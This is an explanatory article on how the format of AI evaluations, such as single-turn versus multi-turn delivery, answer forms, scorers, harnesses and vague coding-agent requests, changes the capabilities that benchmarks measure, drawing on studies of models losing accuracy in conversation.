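# How evaluation format changes which AI capabilities are measured

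## What an AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations today test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce text in reply. Developers publish scores when they release a model, businesses compare scores before they buy, and governments run their own tests to judge, for instance, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which use a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring answers so that systems can be compared.

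A model's score depends partly on the evaluation format, which is everything about a test except the underlying task and the model. The format includes the wording of each task, whether the model gets it in one message or several, the form of the answer, the scoring rule, the tools, and the computing budget. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide for outside testers by government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, uses the term "protocol" for nearly the same thing.

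### A gas bill as a test question

To test whether a model can divide a shared cost, a test-maker might set the following task. Three tenants have a gas bill of £180 for a 30-day month. Two of them lived in the house all month, the third for only 12 days, and they have agreed to pay in proportion to days. What does the third tenant owe? The tenants spent 72 days in the house in total, so each day costs £2.50 and the third tenant owes £30.

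The wording above is fully specified because it contains everything needed to produce the answer the scorer accepts. Without the agreement about days, the request is underspecified. A model could sensibly split the bill equally and answer £60, or ask how the tenants want to divide it. A scorer that accepts only £30 would fail both responses.

A test can also be single-turn, where the model gets one message and answers once, or multi-turn, where the exchange runs over several messages. In a multi-turn test, a tenant might first ask for a third of the bill and only later mention that he moved out on day 12. A model that has already answered £60 must then revise that answer, which the single-turn version never requires.

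The test-maker also chooses the form of the answer. The model may be allowed to write freely, told to give only a number, or required to choose from £24, £30, £60 and £75, a format called forced choice. Under forced choice, a model that cannot do the sum will be right one time in four by guessing, and a model inclined to ask a question cannot do so. The wrong options also affect the difficulty. Taking 12/30 of an equal share gives £24, a tempting mistake, so leaving that option out would make the question easier.

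The scorer can be as simple as an exact match, which compares the answer with a stored string of characters. If the stored string is "30", the reply "thirty pounds" fails. A second language model acting as judge would probably accept that reply, but it would make some errors of its own. Even a scorer that works as intended can fail to measure what the task was meant to test. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a model that failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

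The harness is the software around the model that supplies the prompts and tools, sets the limits and picks the answer out of the reply. A harness that takes the last number it finds would record 75 instead of 30 from the correct reply "The third tenant owes £30 and the other two owe £75 each". A harness might also supply a calculator, or cut the reply off before the model has finished its working. Some harnesses run the model as an agent, which means running it in a loop with tools so that it can act over many steps. For example, it might search the tenants' emails for the date one of them left.

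Most benchmarks have no user. A test-maker who wants one can recruit people or use a user simulator, which is a language model that plays the user. Real tenants forget to mention the 12 days, copy the bill wrongly or misread the reply, so a test with real people measures how well the person and the model do together.

### Capability and observed performance

The model's observed performance is what it did with the gas bill in one test. Its capability is what it can do under stated conditions, which a tester has to infer from that performance. The tester can overestimate the model's arithmetic because of the lucky guess among four options, or underestimate it because of the harness that recorded 75.

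Testers try to close the gap through elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget to bring out an ability that the default settings may hide. But a tester who keeps adjusting until the score rises may only have fitted the prompt to those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises testers to tune on one set of questions and report results on another, and lists failing to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

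The phrase "under some stated conditions" is essential to the definition. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write the behaviour of a system in use as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools, interface) and C is the context, including the users and the kind of work. Their subject is alignment, roughly whether a system behaves as people intend, but the formula fits capability equally well. They imagine a model that advises clinicians on drug interactions. In one installation it answers the question immediately, while in another it must collect the patient's history, medications and allergies before making a recommendation. Both installations use the same model, so testing the model alone could not reveal the difference.

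That case is hypothetical, but Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran three models under four kinds of scaffolding and had trained coders rate 180 transcripts. Instructions meant to help users check an answer raised one model's rating for this to the maximum but left another's unchanged. So a tester cannot measure a prompt's effect on one model and use it to correct the results of every other model.

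Reports of such effects often confuse percentage-point changes with relative changes. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) found that average performance fell from 90% to 65% when models received their instructions piece by piece over several messages. This result can be described correctly in ways that leave very different impressions. Performance fell by 25 percentage points, the difference between the two scores, or by about 28% relative to the original score (25 divided by 90). Failures rose from 10 in 100 to 35 in 100, which is three and a half times as many.

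### Why single-turn tests became the default

Early language models could not hold a conversation, so there was little point in testing them in one. Laban and Hayashi give BART, GPT-2 and T5, all from 2019, as examples. The conversational systems of the time were specialised programs with a language model as one component, and their builders evaluated them with human judges or in competitions such as Amazon's Alexa Prize. People who worked on the language models themselves tested them on single tasks. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) finds that work on improving models also concentrated on isolated prompts, so for years researchers built models and tests around the same format.

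That reason no longer applied after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the single-turn format was still easy to use. A single-turn question is the same for every model, every time. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so two models soon face different tests. Real users produce the most natural conversations, as Laban and Hayashi acknowledge, but studies with them are hard to enlarge and repeat. Scoring is also simpler when a complete question has one correct answer that a computer can check.

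*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that such benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Limited resources constrain even research into the quality of benchmarks. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They left out every task that was not single-turn, to save computing, and everything that needed human scoring. The study still took about 1,050 hours on H200s, which are high-end AI chips.

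The convenience of automated scoring affects which abilities get measured. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating scoring favours whatever a machine can score easily, and that testers can end up measuring that instead of what they wanted to know.

*The Second Half* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Shunyu Yao, identifies two assumptions in the standard design. The first is that the system receives a task, works on it without human involvement and gets a score. Yao points out that people don't deal with customer service by sending one long message and waiting ten minutes for a complete answer. The second assumption is that tasks are independent. A tester with 500 tasks runs each from a fresh start and averages the results, whereas a software engineer gets better at fixing a company's code as she comes to know it. In the gas-bill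 test, for example, a model that has handled the same house for eleven months gets no credit for knowing who moved out.

Yao thinks the assumptions were reasonable while models were weak, because almost any gain in intelligence also made them more useful. Later, AI systems were passing bar exams and winning at olympiad level, but the economy had barely changed. Yao suspects that unrealistic tests are the root cause. The essay offers no experiment to support this, and slow economic change could have other causes, such as the time firms need to reorganise their work. The essay's description of the two assumptions is accurate even if unrealistic tests are not the cause.

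Some newer benchmarks include a user. Yao cites Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from different models, and tau-bench, where a simulated customer talks to an agent. But of the eleven benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues audited, only four dealt mainly with interaction, each covering a different part of it, and none scored whether a reply helped the user check it.

### Construct validity

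A developer may test a model on a thousand questions like the gas-bill one and announce that it scored 95% on "financial reasoning". Whether the score supports that claim depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match. Any of the three can be flawed. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K broadly valid for school mathematics but less clearly valid for "logical reasoning" in general. They also note that its creators gave their own model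 a calculator but did not include one in the benchmark, so two laboratories could get different scores just because their set-ups differ.

One review of how researchers build benchmarks started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 or 2020, depending on the conference, through 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered a fixed list of questions about each paper they kept.

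| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Used multiple choice, at least in part | 40.0% |
| Scored by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Scored by exact match only | 40.7% |
| Used a language model as judge, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Used human ratings, at least in part | 13.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
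| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned phenomena whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness". The counts cover only what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is. Bean and colleagues' reviewers also agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read, and the conferences leave out benchmarks that companies publish on their own. But the gap between the 81.3% that used exact match and the 13.0% that used human ratings is far too wide for these limitations to explain.

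Desai and colleagues analyzed benchmark scores instead of papers. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models similarly, and their rankings should be less similar to those from a test of something else. But among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of format. Isolating it requires holding the task fixed and changing one part of the test.

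### The best a model can do and what it usually does

Validity also depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester might give the model the complete gas-bill question, a calculator and ten attempts, and count the task as solved if any attempt is right. Tenants don't use chatbots this way, so the result is a poor guide to what a tenant would get, but it is a good test of whether the model can do the sum at all. Someone assessing the risk of cyberattacks needs this kind of upper bound, since an attacker can also try ten times. A company choosing a model for its help desk needs a test that resembles the help desk. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) criticizes agent benchmarks for conflating the needs of people who develop models with those of people who build products with them.

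The two quantities can differ widely even on easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find simple, in groups of four close variants, and ran each prompt six times on 18 models. From these runs they estimated how often a model would get at least one answer right in 16 attempts, four at each variant, and how often it would get all 16 right. The five best models reached 100% on the lenient measure and averaged 85.8% on the strict one. On a single try they scored 96% to 98%. A model that scored 97% and made its mistakes at random would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time, so the failures must be concentrated in particular tasks, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during construction, so the figures do not estimate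 how often models fail in ordinary work.

Nathan Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* discusses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week in February 2026. Their benchmark scores were almost equal and, in Lambert's judgement, gave no basis for choosing between them. People found differences in usability and in behaviour over long tasks by working with the models. The scores were still good evidence that the two models could solve problems of about the same difficulty under test conditions.

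## Giving a task in one message or over several

A tester can isolate the effect of conversation by taking questions that a model already answers well in one message and spreading the same information over several messages. Laban and Hayashi did this on a large scale and found the drop from 90% to 65% described above. Their study appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and later researchers have reused its questions and procedure.

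### One question in five messages

One of the questions comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. That is 8 an hour, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the conversational version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Separate messages then mention his sister, his rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. If the melting comes last, a model that answers just before then will divide 60 by 20 and give 3 hours, which is correct on the facts so far. It must revise that answer when the last message arrives.

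Laban and Hayashi used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to split each instruction into pieces and reword them so that each made sense alone. The first piece had to state the overall aim, and the rest had to work in any order. They then joined the pieces into a list and discarded the instruction if the list's score was less than 80% of the original wording's score. Team members checked the remaining instructions by hand.

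In the conversations, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It sees all the pieces of the task and the exchange so far, then picks the piece that fits best and rephrases it. Each message reveals at most one piece, and the model under test isn't told that more information is coming. After each reply, GPT-4o-mini decides whether it contains an attempted answer or something else, such as a clarifying question. A program scores any answer by the original benchmark's method. The conversation ends at the first correct answer or when the pieces run out. This should favour the conversation format, because the model can make several attempts there but only one when it gets the whole task in a single message.

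Laban and Hayashi compared three main conditions. In the full condition, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In the concatenated condition, it gets the instruction reworded as separate pieces, in a bulleted list in one message. In the split condition, which they call "sharded", a simulated user reveals those pieces one by one. If a model does well with the original and the list but badly in conversation, the rewording did not cause the failure.

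The 600 instructions covered six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, choosing calls to software tools, solving school mathematics problems, describing a table in a sentence, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Fifteen models each attempted every instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations at a cost of about $5,000.

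### How far scores fell

Scores fell for all 15 models and on nearly every task. Besides the 25-point fall from 90% to 65%, Laban and Hayashi report an average relative drop of 39%. This headline figure is higher than the 28% calculated earlier because they divide the conversational score by the single-message score for each model and task, then average these ratios.

The average relative drop counts every task equally, including those with low scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on code, a loss of 24 points, or a quarter of its score. On summaries it fell from 26.5 to 13.3, a loss of only 13 points but half its score, so the summaries raise the average relative drop. The 90% can't be an average over all six tasks, because even the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 78% on them when given each task in a single message.

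With the concatenated list, models kept 95.1% of their score on the original wording. The filter on instructions guarantees some of that closeness, but it would have allowed a loss of up to 20%. Small models kept less, and the three weakest on this measure kept between 86% and 92%.

Few people reveal a problem one fact at a time, so Laban and Hayashi also split 31 instructions into two to eight messages and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. Both models became much less consistent when an instruction was split into just two messages, and splitting it further made little difference.

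Repeating the information helped only partly. In one variant, the user restates every piece in a final message and the model tries again. In another, each new message repeats all the earlier ones.

| Condition (four tasks) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Joined list, one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Split over several messages | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Split, then a recap at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
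| Split, repeating everything each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The recap contains the same facts as the joined list, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it. The main difference is the conversation that came before the recap, so Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with all their requirements in a single message.

A long exchange does not lower scores by itself. When Laban and Hayashi had the two OpenAI models translate a German document two sentences at a time, scores did not fall. Each message added sentences to translate without changing the answer to an earlier message, whereas the detail that the snowballs melt changes the whole calculation.

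*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations in which every user message was a complete request on a related topic. A language model judged each final reply against a fixed reference reply from an older model, GPT-4. GPT-5.2 won 82.1% of these comparisons at the end of a conversation and 83.5% when it got the same request alone. GPT-5 Chat's win rate was 5 points lower in conversation. The judge also compared each model's conversational reply with the same model's single-message reply, and preferred the conversational one 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat, where 50% would mean no difference.

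### Aptitude and unreliability

An average of 60% could mean that a model always solves six questions in ten, or that it solves every question six times in ten. To tell these apart, Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction N = 10 times, scored each run from 0 to 100, and calculated three quantities from the scores S₁ to S_N:

- mean performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
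- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Laban and Hayashi calculated aptitude and unreliability for each instruction, then averaged the results. From the full to the split condition, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that models lose little of their ability in conversation but become much less dependable.

Part of that conclusion follows from the definitions. On four of the six tasks, answers are either right or wrong, so every run scores 100 or 0. The table shows what happens to one such question, with percentiles calculated by linear interpolation, the default in much statistical software.

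| Successes in ten runs | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With nine successes in ten runs, the 90th percentile is 100 and the 10th percentile is 90, nine-tenths of the way from the single 0 to the next score, 100. With six successes, the mean drops by 30 points and the 10th percentile falls to 0, but aptitude, the 90th percentile, stays at 100. Aptitude is still 100 with two successes, so a model could go from nine correct runs to two on every question with no measured loss of aptitude.

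On these tasks, average aptitude is roughly the share of questions that a model solves at least twice in ten tries. The small drop in aptitude rules out the possibility that conversation made four questions in ten impossible and left the others untouched, because aptitude would then have fallen to 60 and unreliability would have stayed at zero. Laban and Hayashi found that models could still solve most of the questions in conversation, but a model that nearly always succeeds can have the same aptitude score as one that rarely does.

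Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a language model's choice of each word, did not solve the problem. When GPT-4o received the full instructions at once, a temperature of zero reduced its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversation, its unreliability stayed at around 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some variation remains at that setting in practice, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the exchange.

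Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a similar pattern in systems that search a collection of documents before each reply. They split 750 questions, each requiring facts from several documents, across several messages and tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Answer quality fell by 11.7%, unreliability rose by 47%, and aptitude dropped by only 1.9 points. The fall in quality was far smaller than 39%, but the questions and scoring also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence that models have improved.

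### Results from newer models

All 15 models Laban and Hayashi tested date from April 2025 or earlier. A more recent paper, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adapted 414 of the same questions into a benchmark called Intent-Eval. Eight models averaged 91.7% when given the original instructions in one message and 55.4% when a simulated user revealed them in pieces. This relative drop of about 40% is almost the same as in 2025, although Intent-Eval includes only four of the six tasks and scores only the final reply.

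The average hides large differences between tasks. The table shows five of the eight models, including two older, smaller ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B. Each cell gives the single-message score first, then the conversation score.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Databases | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
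| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73 → 41 | 92 → 64 | 86 → 38 | 97 → 52 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45 → 25 | 76 → 34 | 79 → 22 | 93 → 56 |

On code, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 3 points, and one of the models not shown lost none, so a large loss in conversation is not inevitable. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may have made models more robust on code. The same models still lost at least half their score on databases and tool calls. The eight models tested are mostly small or fast versions, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better.

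Some of these scores probably reflect the test as much as the models. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on databases, or 45 to 46 of the 107 questions. Models of such different strength would rarely score so similarly by chance. The paper's appendices describe no rule that caps the score, and a Google model, Gemma 4, went from 42.1% to 64.5% on the same questions after extra training. Scores above 43% are therefore possible, but all five models may be failing the same questions for the same reason.

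In the tool-call column, Llama 3.1-8B had the highest conversational score of all eight models, even though it was one of the weakest when given the task in a single message. One possible cause is the answer format. The task requires function calls without explanatory text, so a model that adds an explanation could fail even if it understood the request.

Intent-Eval also lacks Laban and Hayashi's joined-list condition. Its single-message version uses the original wording, so the 36-point fall includes any harm from splitting and rewording the task as well as the effect of conversation. That harm could be considerable on database questions. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, a 2026 paper discussed below, reports that GPT-5.4-mini solved only 63.6% of the 107 database questions when given the pieces joined in one message. But GPT-4.1 reached 86.5% with Laban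 and Hayashi's joined lists, so differences in procedure must matter as well.

Intent-Eval was designed mainly to test what happens when users consider a change. In one question, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and each does 20 tasks, so Jairus earns $6 more. The user suggests that Jairus might earn $0.90 and then rejects the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8.

A rejected change like this lowered the eight models' average by a further 8.1 points, and an accepted one lowered it by 5.6. Even two clarifying questions that changed nothing lowered it by 4.4 points. Chen and colleagues found the rejected content in 60% of the wrong answers to questions that a model had answered correctly before the rejected change and incorrectly after it.

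Part of this difficulty does not depend on the number of messages. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points compared with the plain request when the suggestion and its rejection both appeared at the end of a single message.

### Anchoring on earlier replies

The leading explanation for why models do worse when a task is spread over several messages is that they anchor on what they have already written. The early answer of 3 hours stays in the text the model reads before each reply, so it can influence the calculation even after the user mentions the melting.

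Laban and Hayashi's logs fit this account. On code and mathematics, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Correct programs were also 27% longer when the task was given over several messages than in one, possibly because models were patching old attempts instead of starting again. These are correlations, however, and some questions may both invite early guesses and be harder to solve.

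A more direct test removes the model's earlier replies and keeps only the user's messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examines such cuts in real conversations. It calls errors and habits of style that spread from one reply to the next "context pollution". Quality mostly held up when a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply, or when the model was given only the latest exchange. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without the earlier conversation.

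*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) applies the test to Laban and Hayashi's questions. On the complete set of database questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% when given the whole conversation and 69.2% when its own replies were deleted. The second score is slightly better than the 63.6% it scored when the pieces were joined into one message, so its earlier replies could account for the entire drop in score on these questions when the task was spread over several messages. Deleting replies raised scores on code much more, from 15.8% to 73.7% for GPT-5-mini. But the researchers had picked code questions that the model tended to fail, so a second try alone would raise the score.

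Deleting the model's earlier turns works on these questions because the user's messages together contain everything the model needs. The same paper tests agents on tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench in which an agent diagnoses a customer's phone problem with software tools. The results of these checks are only on the agent's side of the conversation. Three models scored between 68% and 79% with the full record and 0% without their earlier turns, when they repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps.

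Ordinary chats fall between these extremes. A user who writes "sharpen sentence 2" is referring to a draft that exists only in the model's earlier reply.

The paper proposes a more selective remedy called AC3, in which a second model reads only the user's messages and describes what the user currently wants. It then checks the earlier replies against that description. In one version, the conversation restarts from the description and the work that passed. This raised GPT-5.4-mini to 75.7% on the database questions, whereas an ordinary summary of the conversation left it at about 50%.

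The second model was also prone to anchoring. In a small test on mathematics, AC3 scored 80% when the second model could not see the earlier replies while writing its description and 40% when it could. On tau2-bench, no version of AC3 beat keeping the full record.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a smaller average effect in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took 2,973 finished conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and replayed the user's messages with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by 2.7 points out of 100. In a subset of conversations, padding the replacements to the original length gave nearly the same result, so the benefit did not come from shortening the conversation.

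Next, Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the score, but most replacements changed nothing. Some of the failed conversations would have succeeded if rerun without any edits. For one model, Qwen3-14B, they also replayed conversations unedited, and the edited versions still did better on average.

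Earlier replies therefore cause some of the loss, and the harm seems to come from a few of them. The average gain was 2.7 points, so other causes may also contribute. For example, Laban and Hayashi noticed that summaries written late in a conversation cited documents from the first and last messages more often than documents from the middle.

### Whether the simulated user distorts the question

A simulated user could also lower scores by garbling the question, such as by leaving out that the snowballs melt. Laban and Hayashi inspected 200 conversations by hand and found that the simulated user revealed exactly one piece of the question in 96% of its messages, and that about 98% of the conversations were sound. Chen and colleagues checked 2,317 messages in Intent-Eval and judged that 98.6% conveyed the relevant information.

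These checks compare the messages with the pieces, so they would miss a detail lost when GPT-4o split the original question into pieces. Only the joined-list condition can detect such a loss.

Handa and Azad used the joined list to separate the loss from rewording the question from the loss from spreading it over several messages. When models answered from memory, without searching any documents, their average score was 4 points lower in the conversation than on the original question. Rewording accounted for 2.5 of those points and spreading the question over several messages for 1.5.

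With a simple keyword search called BM25, rewording lowered the score by 11.7 points because the search depends on the exact words. The conversation then raised it by 5.2 points because the system searched again after every message. A tester who compared only the original with the conversation would have seen a 6.5-point drop and could easily have attributed it to the wrong cause.

Simulated users that invent their own requests make more mistakes. For *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) had a language model play users who begin with a vague request and then ask two follow-up questions. A second step checked 1,272 of the simulated messages for faults, such as facts that nobody had mentioned, and rewrote 536. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, people preferred the rewritten message 63.3% of the time.

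All nine agents in the study did worse on the follow-up questions than on the opening request. The best agent resolved 69.6% of individual requests but completed 39.8% of the conversations. The follow-ups are new questions, so they may also be harder.

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still be unrealistic. Laban and Hayashi think their results underestimate the problem, because their conversations always provide all the necessary information by the end and real ones may not. But real people can help in ways that the simulated user cannot. The Intent-Eval simulator may use only facts from the pieces and must ignore anything the model has calculated, so it never objects that 3 hours is wrong because the snowballs melt. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) acknowledges that the users in current benchmarks all behave similarly.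 *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) measures how often simulators repeat, skip or add information, but only tests with real people can show which of these errors matter most.

### Training models to cope

If conversation mostly hides an ability the model still has, training should be able to recover it without teaching new mathematics. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tried this on five models that are small by current standards (3 to 14 billion parameters). They first trained each model to hold off on answering, or ask for missing details, until it had enough information.

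In the next stage, each model served as its own teacher. One copy got the joined list in a single message, while another went through the conversation. At each step of the final answer, training moved the conversational copy's next-word probabilities closer to those of the copy with the list. Both copies had the same facts by then, so the difference between them came from the conversation. After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message score on mathematics. A little more training also recovered most of the loss on databases and tool calls.

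*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) targets anchoring more directly. During training, it compares each mid-conversation reply with what the model would probably have written without its earlier replies. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, improved its conversational score from 52.8% to 66.1% across four tasks. Its scores with full instructions in one message changed by at most 2.3 points.

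These gains are good evidence that much of the loss in small models comes from how they behave in conversation, and that their underlying ability is intact. They are weaker evidence that the trained models would serve real users better, because the training conversations were made by splitting tasks across messages in nearly the same way as the test.

Training can also weaken a model's other abilities. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the model Olmo 3 on 10,000 artificial conversations, its conversational replies improved, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. Training the model instead to prefer the better of two replies avoided most of that drop.

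*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* attributes the loss to a gap between what users express and what models understand, again rather than to missing ability. It argues that larger models alone will not close this gap and proposes a separate component that turns the user's scattered messages into explicit instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash had only small losses on code, so a model can sometimes manage without such a component, but these results do not show whether size or training made the difference.

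Training models to handle changes that a user suggests and then rejects has proved harder. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained four models on conversations that included clarifications, accepted changes and rejected changes, which raised the models' average score on Intent-Eval from 40.3% to 51.1%. When the user had rejected a change, the trained models averaged only 38.6%, slightly less than models trained only to imitate correct answers.

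## Vague requests to coding agents

In the conversations Laban and Hayashi studied, the user eventually supplied every fact the model needed. Developers often leave facts out of their requests to coding agents, which read and edit a software project's files and run commands there. The agent then has to find the missing facts in the code, ask for them or guess. Most benchmarks for coding agents follow SWE-bench, which takes bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects and runs the projects' own tests on the agent's changes. The usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks in which the changes pass those tests.

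### What developers type

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish logs of their work with coding agents. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) uses 718 requests from an earlier version of these logs. Each is the first message of a session, written by a person, and asks for new code or a bug fix. A language model sorted the contents of these requests into categories based on GitHub's forms for reporting problems.

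In 88% of the requests, developers gave only a statement of the problem, sometimes with extras such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used versions of SWE-bench, gave this little information.

| Information included | Developers' requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
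| Bug fixes: software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |

One example from Kim and colleagues is a request to fix a server that crashes on empty input. The developer doesn't say what the server should do instead. It could return an empty result, show an error message or fall back on a default value, and the project's tests may accept only one of these.

Agents probably have more to work with than the 88% figure suggests. Kim and colleagues removed 523 opening messages because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written them in its planning mode. An agent that starts from such a plan has more than a bare complaint. The count also ignores everything developers said later in the session. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the people in the logs are early adopters.

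*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,530 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. About 74% opened with a precise description of what was wrong and 24% with a vague one. Only a fifth included a correct idea of the cause. These figures are compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because a developer can describe a crash exactly without saying what the program should do instead.

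### The same tasks with less information

In *Saving SWE-Bench*, which first appeared in October 2025, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang had already rewritten benchmark tasks in the style of real requests. They changed the content and style of each request together, so their method could not show which of the two affected the score.

Kim and colleagues chose 381 tasks whose descriptions either contained every category of information or could be filled in from the test environment. A language model assigned each sentence to a category and reworded the text in the casual, direct style of the logs. The researchers could then remove one category at a time without changing the code, the reference solution or the tests. Each model tested received one message, could take up to 100 steps and could not ask questions.

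When the requests contained only what developers usually provide, the resolve rate fell for all seven models, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and the weakest model, MiniMax M3, from 34.1% to 30.1%. The average drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7 points).

Four of the models also attempted versions with different categories removed. On bug fixes, the casual style made no difference on average. Removing the reproduction steps, the environment and the additional information lowered scores by only 1.8 points altogether. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8.0 points, a statistically significant drop for each model. Reproduction steps may matter little because an agent can trigger the bug itself by running the program, which wouldn't tell it what the developer wants.

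For feature requests, the most useful addition was the motivation, which raised scores by 3.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 7.1 points. The other three models gained between 1.8 and 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. A feature request already describes the desired behaviour, so there is less left to add.

The ranking of the models also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, but only half a point ahead of third place. None of the seven was among the strongest coding models of the time, so the loss may be larger or smaller for the strongest models.

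### Requirements that arrive during the work

*SWE-Interact* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a developer reveals the requirements gradually. It takes 75 complicated tasks from three benchmarks and gives the full instructions to a language model that plays the developer. The simulated developer begins with a short, vague request and approves any reasonable plan. When the agent presents its work, the simulated developer inspects the code and points out one problem at a time until it is satisfied. The tests and scoring rules from each task's original benchmark then determine whether the final code is correct.

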